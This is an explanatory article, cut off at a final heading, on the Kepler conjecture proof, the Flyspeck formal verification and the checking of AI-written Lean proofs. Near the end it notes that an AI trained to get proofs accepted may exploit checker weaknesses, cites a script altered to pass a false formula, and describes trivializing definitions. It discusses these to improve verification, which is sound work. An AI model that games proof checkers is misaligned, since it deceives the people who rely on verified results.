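# The Kepler conjecture proof and the Flyspeck project as a precedent for checking AI reasoning

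## The 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture and why its referees stopped

The Kepler conjecture is the claim that no packing of equal balls in three-dimensional space is denser than the pyramid stacking grocers use for oranges, which fills about 74 percent of space. In 1998 Thomas Hales, a mathematician then at the University of Michigan, and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that relied heavily on computer calculation. Twelve referees worked on it for years and gave up without certifying it. Hales responded with Flyspeck, a project to have a computer check every logical step, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. AI systems now write proofs faster than mathematicians can read them, and the Kepler case is an early, well-documented example of what people can do when referees are unable to finish checking a proof.

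### The conjecture and the early attempts

Density here means the fraction of a container that the balls fill, in the limit as the container grows. In the grocer's pyramid, or face-centred cubic packing, every ball touches twelve others. Each ball's Voronoi cell is the region of space closer to its centre than to any other ball's centre. If the balls have radius 1, every cell in the pyramid is the same twelve-sided solid with volume 4√2. Each ball has volume 4π/3, so the balls fill a fraction π/√18, or about 0.7405, of space. Infinitely many other packings have the same density, because each new layer of balls can sit in either of two sets of hollows in the layer below, so the conjecture is only that no packing is denser.

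Johannes Kepler stated the conjecture in 1611, in a booklet on why snowflakes have six corners. Carl Friedrich Gauss knew that the pyramid arrangement is the densest of the lattice packings, in which the spheres' centres form a regular repeating grid, as Hales (2022) recounts in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. The question remained open for irregular packings, and David Hilbert included it in his list of open problems in 1900.

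In his opening chapter to *The Kepler Conjecture* (Hales and Ferguson, 2011), the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias explains that irregular packings are hard to exclude because an infinite packing has infinitely many coordinates to vary. Mathematicians therefore try to prove a stronger statement about a finite piece of the packing, namely that each ball, taken with its near neighbours, leaves at least as much empty space as a ball in the pyramid does. László Fejes Tóth, a Hungarian geometer, proposed this strategy in 1953. In 1964 he conceded that the function to be minimised was too intricate for an exact answer, but, "mindful of the rapid development of our computers", he thought a very good approximation was imaginable.

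The simplest local claim is false. When twelve balls surround a central one at the corners of a regular icosahedron, the central ball fills about 75.5 percent of its Voronoi cell, more than in the pyramid. Such clusters cannot fill all of space, so extra gaps appear nearby, and a workable rule has to assign some of the empty space around a ball to its neighbours. Nobody knew until the proof was finished how far this sharing had to reach, or whether a given rule would yield the exact bound.

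Mathematicians also had a recent reason to be wary, because ordinary refereeing had already passed one proof of the conjecture that most of them came to reject. Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley announced that proof in 1990 and sent it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, whose reviewers found difficulties. He then took it to the *International Journal of Mathematics*, which published a revised version of 93 pages in 1993, about a year after receiving the paper. Hales and three other mathematicians objected in print, and Hales followed with explicit counterexamples to some of its claims. Hales writes that the research area "became toxic" for a few years.

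### How the 1998 proof works

Hales and Ferguson kept Fejes Tóth's strategy but designed their own local rule. The full argument consists of about 300 pages of text and three computer programs.

Hales and Ferguson begin the text by dividing space into pieces that are a hybrid of Voronoi cells and tetrahedra with corners at four ball centres. They needed 49 pages to define these pieces and the score that goes with them, and accepted this inelegance to bring the later calculations within reach of a computer. This approach reduces the problem to one ball and its near neighbours, because if no such cluster beats the bound, no packing does.

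There are still infinitely many clusters, since any ball can shift slightly. Hales and Ferguson sorted them using graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Each point represents a neighbouring ball, and a line joins two points when their balls lie close together. These graphs are planar, meaning they can be drawn without any lines crossing. Hales and Ferguson then proved a long list of properties that the graph of any counterexample must have. A graph with all these properties is called "tame". Only finitely many tame graphs exist, and the first program generates them all. Szpiro (2006), in *Proving the Proof*, puts the number of arrangements left to examine at 5,000.

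A tame graph is only a pattern. In a real counterexample, balls would have to fit that pattern without overlapping, and their distances and angles would have to satisfy a system of nonlinear conditions that is very hard to solve. The second program instead uses looser, linear conditions, which involve only sums of the unknowns multiplied by constants. Any real cluster would also satisfy these conditions, so if they have no common solution, the cluster cannot exist. Checking whether they have one is a linear program, a standard type of problem in which one optimises a linear quantity under linear conditions. Where one linear program did not suffice, Hales split the case into smaller ones and tested each. There were about 100,000 linear programs in all.

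The argument depends throughout on nonlinear inequalities about the geometry of small groups of balls, which the third program proves. It uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges certain to contain the true value, so rounding errors cannot produce a false result. For example, one can prove that x(1 − x) stays below 0.35 for every x between 0 and 1 by bounding each factor separately. Over the whole range, this gives a bound of 1 × 1 = 1, which is too large to prove the claim. If the range is cut into ten equal slices, the bound between 0.4 and 0.5 is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and no slice gives a larger one, so ten small calculations prove the claim for every x. The inequalities in the Kepler proof have several variables and need far more slices.

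Once the linear programs have eliminated every tame graph, no counterexample remains and the conjecture follows.

### The refereeing and the "99 percent"

Robert MacPherson, a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and an editor of the *Annals*, was uneasy about the computer part of the proof but invited Hales to submit it. Most journals use one to three referees, but MacPherson appointed twelve, led by László's son, Gábor Fejes Tóth of the Rényi Institute in Budapest. Hales said in the University of Pittsburgh's *It's the way things stack up* (2001) that the referees had been working since September 1998 and had to check the computer code as well as the logic.

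The referees needed to know whether the programs did what the proof required. Rerunning them would have done little to establish this, because a faulty program would repeat its mistakes. The code with its inputs and outputs came to three gigabytes, too much for anyone to inspect. So, according to Szpiro, the referees ran consistency checks, reconstructed the thinking behind each step of the proof, and studied the assumptions and logic behind the code. Much of this took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University.

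Szpiro writes that in July 2002 Fejes Tóth put the panel's confidence in the proof at 99 percent. The referees had found no mistakes or gaps, but they could not rule out errors because they had not checked all of the code line by line. Szpiro, who first published this account in 2003, paraphrases the figure rather than quoting the report. Science (2005) repeated it in quotation marks, and it is still associated with the proof. Szpiro does quote a letter from MacPherson to Hales, which is bleaker. In the quoted passage, MacPherson gives no percentage and tells Hales that the referees have not certified the proof and will not be able to do so in future, "because they have run out of energy".

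Lagarias described the same review more warmly in a foreword with Gábor Fejes Tóth, his fellow guest editor of the journal issue that eventually carried the full proof. According to the foreword, quoted in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009), whenever the reviewers examined a particular assertion in detail, they found it "essentially correct", and they became strongly convinced that the approach was right. The two accounts are compatible, because the referees tested a good deal of the proof and found that it held up, but could not test the rest.

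### What defeated the referees

The guest editors attributed the difficulty to "a large number of inequalities having little internal structure" and a complicated tree of cases. A mathematician can understand any single step, such as why a particular graph is impossible or how interval arithmetic establishes a particular bound. But there were a great many steps, and they had no common pattern that would have let a reader check a few and infer the others.

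The code made this worse. Hales and colleagues count well over 50,000 lines of programs, in several languages, for Hales's own calculations. Ferguson did many of the calculations with 137,000 lines of separate code. The best-known earlier computer proof was of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours always suffice for a flat map. A later proof of that theorem used fewer than 3,000 lines. Reading is also a poor way to find bugs. In a later article, Hales estimated that commercial software ships with about one undetected bug per hundred lines. At that rate, Hales's and Ferguson's code together would contain nearly 1,900 bugs. Most would presumably not affect the theorem, but somebody would have to find them to confirm that.

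John Conway, one of the mathematicians who had objected to Hsiang's proof, thought the computer as such was responsible for very little of this. He told Ivars Peterson of *Science News* that the problem with such proofs was their length, since a long proof has more places for a slip. This seems right for the text but less convincing for the calculations, because a reader of a long written proof at least has the steps on the page, whereas a program's source code shows only how the computer will produce them.

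Some of the referees' exhaustion was avoidable, because the manuscript consisted of separate papers that read like lab reports, with notation and definitions that varied between them. MacPherson asked for a rewrite, but Hales and Ferguson did not want to spend another year on it. In his letter, MacPherson wondered whether the referees would have reached a definite answer if the text had been clearer from the start. Clearer text might have helped them get further with the written argument, but it probably would not have helped them check three gigabytes of code and data.

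The 99 percent figure expressed the referees' confidence that the proof was correct, after they had studied it closely. They based that confidence on the proof's strategy, its text and the assertions they tested, and could extend it to the code they hadn't read only by assuming that Hales and Ferguson had been as careful there. The figure was not an error rate from a random sample of steps, or the share of the proof they had checked. It concerned whether this argument proved the conjecture, which most mathematicians already believed. The referees could be nearly certain that the proof was sound even if it had repairable faults, such as the gap in the text that Hales and his collaborators later had to fix.

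### Publication and the turn to formal proof

The *Annals* published an abridged version in November 2005. The full proof appeared as six papers in *Discrete & Computational Geometry* in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. According to *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*, the *Annals* editors had planned to print a note warning that it may be impossible to review proofs of this type in full, but dropped the note.

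The *Annals* did adopt a general policy on computer-assisted proofs. Under this policy, which Hales quotes, the computer part of a paper "may not be checked line-by-line". Referees would instead examine how the authors had removed or reduced possible sources of error. *Plus Magazine* compared this to the treatment of experiments, which referees accept if the work meets certain standards and passes consistency checks. The theoretical part still had to meet the old standard. From then on, acceptance by the *Annals* could mean that referees had verified a paper's text but had checked only that the authors had taken reasonable care with the code.

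In January 2003, at the Joint Mathematics Meetings in Baltimore, Hales announced a project to produce a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. He called it Flyspeck, from the initials FPK, for "Formal Proof of Kepler". Hales says he started it out of frustration with the delay and to bypass the referees, though he also expected formal proof to become central to mathematics.

In a formal proof, every step is written out, even those a mathematician would find obvious, so that each follows from stated axioms by fixed logical rules. This produces far too many steps for people to check, so software called a proof assistant checks them. It contains the axioms, the rules of inference and a library of theorems already proved, and it accepts a new result only after checking each inference that leads to it. The method can also be applied to calculations, by formally proving that a program does what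 its specification requires instead of reading the code to look for bugs.

A formal proof answers the referees' difficulty fairly directly, since a computer can keep checking inequalities that all look different long after a person would tire, but it does not answer everyone's objection to the 1998 proof. Among the mathematicians who disapprove of computer-aided proofs, Szpiro quotes Pierre Deligne, a geometer at the Institute for Advanced Study: "I believe in a proof if I understand it." A formal proof is, if anything, harder to understand than an ordinary one. Hales hoped it would give certainty that no step was wrong, and he estimated that it would take about twenty person-years.

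## How the Flyspeck project checked the proof by computer

Most of Flyspeck runs in the proof assistant HOL Light. HOL Light's kernel, the part that determines what counts as a theorem, is only a few hundred lines of code. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes the kernel as three axioms and ten rules of inference. The axioms state that an infinite set exists, that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input, and that one can choose an element from each set in any collection of non-empty sets (the axiom of choice). The rules are similarly basic. For example, one rule produces the theorem a = c from the theorems a = b and b = c.

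HOL Light, which is written in the programming language OCaml, treats "theorem" as a type of data, much like "number". Only the kernel can create data of this type. Users can write whatever programs they like to search for a proof, but those programs must pass every step to the kernel, and an invalid step produces an error instead of a theorem. A bug in the search can therefore waste time or cause it to miss a proof, but it cannot make a false statement into a theorem. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the kernel and the OCaml system and hardware that run it, but not the much larger body of code that found the proof. Specialists have examined the kernel closely and formally proved it correct.

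This arrangement also let students and distant collaborators contribute without a senior mathematician rereading their arguments. Hales writes that a formal proof of any lemma moved the project forward "no matter where, how, or by whom it is produced". According to Mark Adams, one of the project's managers, the contributors' hundreds of thousands of lines of proof script expand into billions of these elementary inferences.

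### Rewriting the text and checking it

When Hales revised his published proof to the precision that a formal proof requires, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. Much of the length came from the complicated hybrid pieces into which he and Ferguson had divided space. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a different division with simpler rules. It made the text much shorter but required more cases and longer computer calculations, which the project intended to check by machine anyway. Hales rebuilt the proof around Marchal's division and published it in 2012 as the book *Dense Sphere Packings*. The team formalized this version, which it calls the blueprint proof, instead of the original.

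The new version uses a short claim about one ball and its neighbours. All balls have radius 1, and a ball's neighbours are those whose centres are between 2 and 2.52 away from its own. Each neighbour has a weight, which is 1 if it touches the ball (distance 2) and falls linearly to 0 at distance 2.52. The claim is that the weights never add up to more than 12. In the grocer's pyramid, twelve balls touch each ball and the next nearest are too far away to count, so the total is exactly 12. Hales showed that at most 15 neighbours need considering, and a separate inequality about Marchal's pieces connects the claim to density.

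The team wrote the blueprint and the formal proof together, and revised the blueprint whenever formalization exposed a problem. They stated every hypothesis explicitly, broke long proofs into short lemmas, and kept the chapters independent so that different groups could work on them. They also limited the number of concepts, because each one needs its own library of formal lemmas before anyone can use it. Hales recalls asking himself every week whether he would help more by revising the mathematics or by formalizing what he already had, and until shortly before the end he always decided to revise. He attributes this partly to being a mathematician, and partly to the proof being new and not having had the usual review, whereas other large projects had started from polished second-generation proofs.

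The formal proof also needed a good deal of ordinary mathematics. John Harrison, the main contributor to HOL Light's libraries, supplied formal theories of volume, convex sets and calculus in several dimensions. He also automated some routine arguments, such as choosing convenient coordinate axes "without loss of generality". The blueprint was not detailed enough in places, so the team wrote an unpublished 84-page appendix to add the missing detail.

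Checking the finished text takes about five hours on a single ordinary processor. Much of that time goes into finding steps, because many of the scripts search for a proof as they run. The team therefore recorded the steps, and replaying the recording takes forty minutes. They also replayed it successfully in HOL Zero, a related proof assistant designed to be especially trustworthy. An error in HOL Light's kernel could have affected this part of the result only if HOL Zero had also accepted the faulty step.

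### The list of graphs

Any counterexample would produce a tame graph, so a counterexample could escape notice if the list of tame graphs was incomplete. In 1998 the list came from a Java program of more than 2,000 lines. Hales and colleagues wrote in their revision of the proof that the referees had given the program only "a passing glance".

Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow in Munich checked this part in the proof assistant Isabelle, and it became the project's first major success. They rewrote the Java program as equations in Isabelle's logic, which let them prove theorems about it. The program starts with a polygon and repeatedly divides unfinished faces, discarding any partial graph that cannot become tame. An error in this pruning could make the program miss a tame graph. Aggressive pruning saves time but is hard to justify formally, so Bauer and Nipkow simplified it. They proved that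 their version never discards a tame graph. It sometimes keeps a graph that is not tame, but this only adds a case for the linear programs to eliminate.

They then had to run the program and compare its output with the stored list. Putting every step of this computation through a kernel would have been far too slow. Isabelle can instead translate such a program into the programming language ML, run it, and accept the outcome as a theorem. This is a compromise, because one has to trust the translation and the ML system as well as the logic. HOL Light doesn't allow it. Later experiments by Alexey Solovyev, another member of the team, suggest that the same check would take about 3,000 hours in HOL Light, compared with a few hours in Isabelle.

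The first formal version, completed in 2006, reduced the original list of more than 5,000 graphs to 2,771, because the old list contained duplicates and some graphs that were not tame. The blueprint proof then changed the definition of tameness, and the list grew to 18,762 graphs. To generate the new list, the program had to work through about two billion graphs, a hundred times as many as before, so Nipkow had to optimise it to keep time and memory manageable.

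### The linear programs

Linear programs must then eliminate every graph on the list. HOL Light derives the linear conditions for each graph from proved facts about distances and angles, replacing each nonlinear quantity with a new variable. For about half the graphs, these conditions are too loose to eliminate the graph, so an auxiliary program splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a distance is above or below a chosen value. This produces 43,078 linear programs.

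Finding out that a linear system has no solution can take a lot of computation, but confirming it is easy. Hales and colleagues give an example with two unknowns:

x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 5, y ≥ 0.

Multiplying x + y ≤ 6 by 1.42 gives 1.42x + 1.42y ≤ 8.52. Adding this to x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15 cancels y and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67. But x is at least 5, so 2.42x is at least 12.1, and the system has no solution. (The paper uses different multipliers, which a program generated, but the argument is the same.)

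The multipliers are a certificate, because anyone who has them can confirm the contradiction with a few multiplications and additions, without knowing how they were found. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a linear system has no solution. Flyspeck obtains them from GLPK, a free, unverified linear programming package. GLPK works with rounded numbers, so its multipliers are slightly off and the variables may not cancel exactly. A second unverified program corrects the multipliers and scales them to whole numbers. HOL Light then adds up the inequalities in exact arithmetic. If the multipliers are wrong, the sum is not a contradiction and the check fails.

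Many of the numbers in the inequalities are irrational. The example above is a rounded version of a system that contains √2, π and √35. HOL Light rounds each number in the direction that loosens the inequality, for example from π up to 3.15, so if the rounded system has no solution, neither does the original.

Steven Obua had earlier formalized a version of this part without splitting into cases. His version eliminated 2,565 of the 2,771 graphs then on the list, and Solovyev completed the work. Checking all 43,078 linear programs takes about 15 hours on one computer, not counting the time to find the multipliers, which the team computed once and saved.

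### The nonlinear inequalities

Everyone expected the last part to be the hardest. The proof relies on nearly a thousand inequalities about the geometry of small groups of balls. Each inequality has up to six variables, because the lengths of a tetrahedron's six edges determine its shape. Flyspeck checked the inequalities with interval arithmetic, as the 1998 proof did, but the plain form of this method gives poor bounds when a variable occurs more than once.

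For x between 1 and 2, arctan x lies between about 0.785 and 1.108. To bound x − arctan x over this range, plain interval arithmetic subtracts the largest arctangent from the smallest x, and the smallest arctangent from the largest x. After rounding outwards, this gives [−0.11, 1.22], which does not establish that the expression is positive. The lower bound is poor because it combines x = 1 with the arctangent of 2, although x cannot be 1 and 2 at once.

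A better bound comes from Taylor's theorem, which limits how far a function can move away from its value at a given point. At the midpoint, x = 1.5, the expression is between 0.517 and 0.518, and its slope is at most 0.693. Its second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, is never larger than 0.5 in size anywhere between 1 and 2. No x in the range is more than 0.5 from the midpoint, so the expression can differ from its midpoint value by at most

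0.693 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5² ≈ 0.409.

It must therefore lie in [0.108, 0.927], so it is positive. The true range is about 0.215 to 0.893. With tighter bounds like this one, the computer usually has to cut the range into fewer slices.

The same procedure handles nearly all the inequalities. If the Taylor bound proves the inequality on a box of possible values, that box is finished. If the function always increases or always decreases in one variable, the program only needs to check one face of the box, which removes that variable. Otherwise the program cuts the box in half and tries again on each half. A few inequalities become equalities at a corner of their box, where no approximate bound can prove them, so the program checks that corner with exact arithmetic.

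Solovyev and Hales divided this work between a search and a check (*Formal Verification of Nonlinear Inequalities with Taylor Interval Approximations*, 2013). An ordinary, unverified program tries the options and writes a "solution certificate", a tree that records where to cut and which argument to use on each piece. HOL Light follows the certificate and proves the bound on each piece itself.

The difficulty was speed. The 1998 programs were fast but hard to verify, because they used the processor's built-in arithmetic and changed its rounding settings in at least 400 places. In HOL Light, the result of every addition or multiplication is a theorem. Solovyev and Hales estimated that this made the formal check about 3,000 times slower than the ordinary program, and that checking all the inequalities would take more than four years on a single computer.

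Solovyev optimised the code heavily. He stored large addition and multiplication tables as theorems, so that HOL Light could look up results it had already proved, and he made the search program find the lowest precision sufficient for each calculation. The team divided the inequalities into more than 23,000 smaller ones and ran them on Microsoft's cloud service in July and August 2014, mostly on 32 processor cores at a time. The run took about 5,000 processor-hours. In October a second run at Radboud University in the Netherlands, on different machines, took about 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results.

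### What the project found and what it cost

The team corrected hundreds of small errors, but the only one they describe as significant was in the "main estimate", the most technically demanding part of the original text. There, Hales simplifies an arrangement by sliding a group of balls as a rigid block until it reaches a convenient position. He had not considered that the block might hit another ball first. The original claim was correct, but Hales and colleagues needed a substantial new argument to show that such a collision never happens, which they included in their revision of the proof, published in a journal in 2010. They found the gap while preparing the blueprint, before most of the text had been formalized, so the discovery owed more to the careful rewriting that formalization required than to the proof assistant.

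Bauer and Nipkow's work also exposed a bug in the Java program, in code that used symmetry to save time. The 1998 computation happened not to run that code, so the original list of graphs was complete. The computation for an early draft of the blueprint proof did run it and missed two graphs. Flyspeck found no error that changed the original proof's conclusion, so the referees' confidence in the proof held up fairly well, but the Java bug was the kind of mistake they had been unable to rule out.

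Because the team formalized the blueprint proof, Hales and colleagues write that they "cannot assert that the original proof has been formally verified to be error free", and the same applies to the original computer code. The blueprint proof divides space differently, its list of graphs is more than three times as long, and Hales says that its collection of nonlinear inequalities is completely different. Adams's own message blurred this distinction by describing Flyspeck as "a formal proof of Hales' 1998 Kepler Conjecture proof". The project established that the theorem is true, which is what most mathematicians wanted to know, but it did not settle whether the 1998 manuscript was correct, which is what MacPherson had asked his referees.

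Flyspeck took about 20 work-years, as Hales had predicted. Its scripts run to about half a million lines, which makes it one of the largest formalizations ever completed. Work on formalizing the text began in earnest in 2008 with funding from the US National Science Foundation, and a conference in Hanoi the following year turned the project into a large international collaboration. The main groups were in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi.

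On 10 August 2014, the Flyspeck team announced that they had finished. The journal *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* received their 22-author paper, *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, that November, accepted it in December 2016 and published it in 2017. In the journal version, Hales, Adams and colleagues (2017) encourage readers to run the five-hour check of the text on their own computers. Hales reports that an anonymous referee reran every part of the verification, including the 5,000-hour calculation.

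## What people still have to check, in Flyspeck and in proofs written by AI

AI systems can now do in days the kind of work that took the Flyspeck team years. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) contrasts Flyspeck, which took 20 work-years and half a million lines, with autoformalization, in which an AI system reads a paper and writes the formal proof. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem this way, though people had to step in whenever the AI got stuck. In March 2026 the company announced a formal proof for sphere packing in 24 dimensions, following the proof by Maryna Viazovska and her collaborators. The first version was about as long as Flyspeck, and pruning later cut it to about 200,000 lines.

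On 4 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of copies of its model Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The only human mathematical input was occasional instructions about what to work on next. Within days the blog Computational Complexity (2026) said the result had "hardly caused a stir".

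Line counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because AI systems write long-winded proofs. Anthropic says the Fermat proof is not yet in a form that would be accepted into Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics for Lean, which is the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. Still, nobody is going to read the whole proof, which Anthropic puts at about 10.5 million lines excluding generated boilerplate.

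This matters less for Fermat's Last Theorem, because Claude followed a version of a proof that mathematicians had accepted since the 1990s. Four days later, OpenAI announced a new result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI proved that a smooth flow, pushed by a suitable force, can break down in finite time, and published a Lean proof alongside the paper. When a theorem is new, the formal proof may be the main reason to believe it, so it is more important to know what the computer has checked and what people still have to check.

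### Whether the formal statement is right

A proof assistant can confirm that a proof establishes a given formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For Flyspeck this is fairly easy to check. A packing of balls of radius 1 appears in the formal statement as a set of points, the balls' centres, with any two points at least 2 apart. The theorem says that for every packing there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number N of centres less than r from the origin satisfies

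N ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

Dividing both sides by r³ gives

N/r³ ≤ π/√18 + c/r.

The left-hand side, N/r³, is the density, because the N balls have total volume 4πN/3 and the spherical container of radius r has volume 4πr³/3. As the container grows, c/r approaches zero, so the bound approaches π/√18, or about 74 percent.

The extra term allows for edge effects. A container of radius 1 can hold one centre, which makes N/r³ equal to 1, well above 0.74. Some balls stick out through the container's surface, but their number grows only like r², while the total grows like r³, so they make no difference in the limit.

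Hales writes that the team deliberately kept volume out of the statement so that readers can understand it without examining a formal theory of volume. The statement still depends on the definitions of π, distance, square roots and counting. In an appendix, Hales and colleagues give a formal theorem showing that these definitions behave as expected. For example, it bounds the difference between π/4 and the partial sums of 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ⋯. A mathematics undergraduate could review all of this in an afternoon.

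Fermat's Last Theorem is just as short, but even a short statement can be formalized incorrectly. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was leading a project to formalize the theorem before Claude did so, writes two lines of Lean that look like the theorem but are false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it. To guard against this kind of mistake, Anthropic used a program to confirm that its theorem matched the version already in Mathlib.

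In his post, Buzzard poses four questions about a collection of Lean code, starting with whether the Lean statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles. The first can be hard to answer when the theorem uses concepts that Mathlib lacks. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Its formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, including those of most of the "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully.

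He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable up to a point. If one of the definitions described the wrong group, a real simple group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and the system couldn't have proved it. But if a definition were too broad, the list would include things that don't belong, and the system could still prove the resulting weaker theorem.

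Sometimes the formal theorem is not the one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with accompanying code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code accompanied the papers. Buzzard has no reason to think the rest would fail his tests, but says nobody has yet run them systematically.

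Some tools make the comparison easier. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that shows each hypothesis of a Lean theorem next to the assumption in the paper that it formalizes, and marks any hypothesis the paper leaves implicit. An author can then compare them without reading the Lean proof. Automating the comparison entirely is harder. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) notes that a computer proof that two versions of a statement are equivalent does not by itself establish that they make the same claim. Any two proved theorems are logically equivalent, including Fermat's Last Theorem and 1 + 1 = 2.

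### Whether the pieces fit together

The Flyspeck proof combines results from separate program runs. The main HOL Light session proves that the Kepler conjecture follows from two assumptions: that the nonlinear inequalities hold and that the list of tame graphs is complete. The team proved both assumptions outside that session, so people have to check that the statements proved there match the assumptions in the main session.

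Hales and colleagues translated the statement of Bauer and Nipkow's theorem about graphs from Isabelle into HOL Light by hand, along with every definition it uses, and HOL Light accepts the translated statement without proof. They call the hand translation their "single greatest vulnerability to error", though they add that it involves only rote translation and no mathematical reasoning. Hales later called it "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". John Harrison made another translation with the help of software in 2018, but Hales says in his retrospective that someone still needs to compare it with the hand translation.

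The difference between the two systems' logics is less worrying. The theorem concerns a bounded collection of finite objects, so one could in principle write it out as a very long but finite combination of yes-or-no statements. If such a statement is provable in one consistent system, it is provable in the other.

The nonlinear inequalities came from about 600 separate HOL Light sessions. HOL Light normally cannot pass a theorem from one session to another without repeating the proof, so the team built a modified version that accepts theorems from other sessions. Before accepting one, it compares a digital fingerprint of the theorem and of every definition, type and axiom behind it. Without this comparison, two sessions could define the same word differently and their theorems could wrongly appear compatible. The team used the modified version only to assemble the inequalities, but a careful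 reader has to examine it too.

Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), argued that projects like Flyspeck need an independent audit, and carried out part of one on Flyspeck. The audit relied on the replay of the main text in HOL Zero, which took about six hours. Adams then checked that nobody had added any axioms, that the final theorem was the same in HOL Light and HOL Zero, and that its statement expressed the Kepler conjecture. He did not audit the graphs, the linear programs or the nonlinear inequalities, and did not fully trace every definition. He says it was not a proper audit, because he had worked on Flyspeck himself.

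Adams's most useful recommendation is that an auditor should assume malicious intent instead of arguing that an innocent error is unlikely. Flyspeck had offered cash bounties for about 700 lemmas, so contributors had a motive to cheat, though Adams did not suggest that anyone had. HOL Light guards well against mistakes, but its proof scripts are ordinary programs, and someone who understands its weaknesses can write one that gets around the kernel. Adams altered a real Flyspeck script so that HOL Light accepted a false formula, and challenged readers to find out how. An auditor could easily overlook the change among hundreds of thousands of lines, but exporting the proof for replay would expose it. The same assumption of malicious intent suits AI-written proofs, since an AI system trained to get proofs accepted may also find ways to get bad ones accepted.

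Large AI-written proofs can avoid some of Flyspeck's difficulties by staying within one system. Lean's developers provide a tool called Comparator, which takes a trusted statement, a submitted proof, and the user's list of axioms that the proof may use. An assumption like Flyspeck's about graphs would have to appear as an extra axiom or an extra hypothesis in the theorem, and Comparator is designed to reject both. Anthropic reports that its Fermat proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

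Comparator is less conclusive when the solver also has to supply a definition. Suppose the challenge is to give an answer, true or false, and prove that a conjecture is equivalent to it. A solver could define the answer as the conjecture itself, which makes the proof trivial and leaves the conjecture unresolved. Lean's documentation therefore calls for an additional verifier, possibly a person, whenever solutions fill in definitions.

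Someone also has to run the check, and a large enough proof requires a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his own computer ran out of memory. He would not comment on the result until he had seen the code compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

### Whether the checker is sound

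A soundness bug is an error in a proof checker that lets it accept a false theorem. Adams writes that virtually every proof assistant has had one. These bugs are more likely in systems with a complicated logical core. Lean's logic is much more complicated than HOL Light's and belongs to the same family as the logic of Coq, an older proof assistant. Adams counted about 13,000 lines of code in Coq's logical core, compared with 900 in HOL Light's.

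In July 2026 the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof. So did nanoda, a checker written independently by another programmer, in a version that was a week out of date. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the disproof relied on two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. The developers have fixed both. De Moura calls the kernel bug a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory.

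A disproof of a famous conjecture was bound to attract attention. If someone had used the same bugs to "prove" a theorem that everybody already believed, people would probably have taken longer to notice. But the episode is some evidence that independent checkers work. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. After the disproof came to light, OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in security. The search found several more mistakes, and nanoda caught all of those too.

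The developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four kernels besides the official one, and that users can run all of them on a project with a single command. One of the four, con-leche, is the first kernel written in Lean to have a formal proof of consistency. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless that set theory is itself contradictory.

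This guarantee assumes that the set theory is consistent, which mathematicians generally believe but cannot prove without assuming something at least as strong. It also depends on the official Lean kernel, which checked the consistency proof. It covers con-leche's code, but not the compiler that turns the code into a running program or the software that supports it while it runs. To reduce this last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. This version, con-ron, uses a different compiler, which is unlikely to have the same bugs.

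An auditor who followed Adams's rule would still worry about the official kernel, because an AI system wrote the consistency proof and could in principle have exploited a bug in that kernel. Checking the proof with other kernels would make this much less likely.

Size is a more practical obstacle. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds. But one recent Lean project exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects that large. So for now, the largest proofs, which people are least able to read, may also be the hardest to check a second time.

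### Whether the written proof is right

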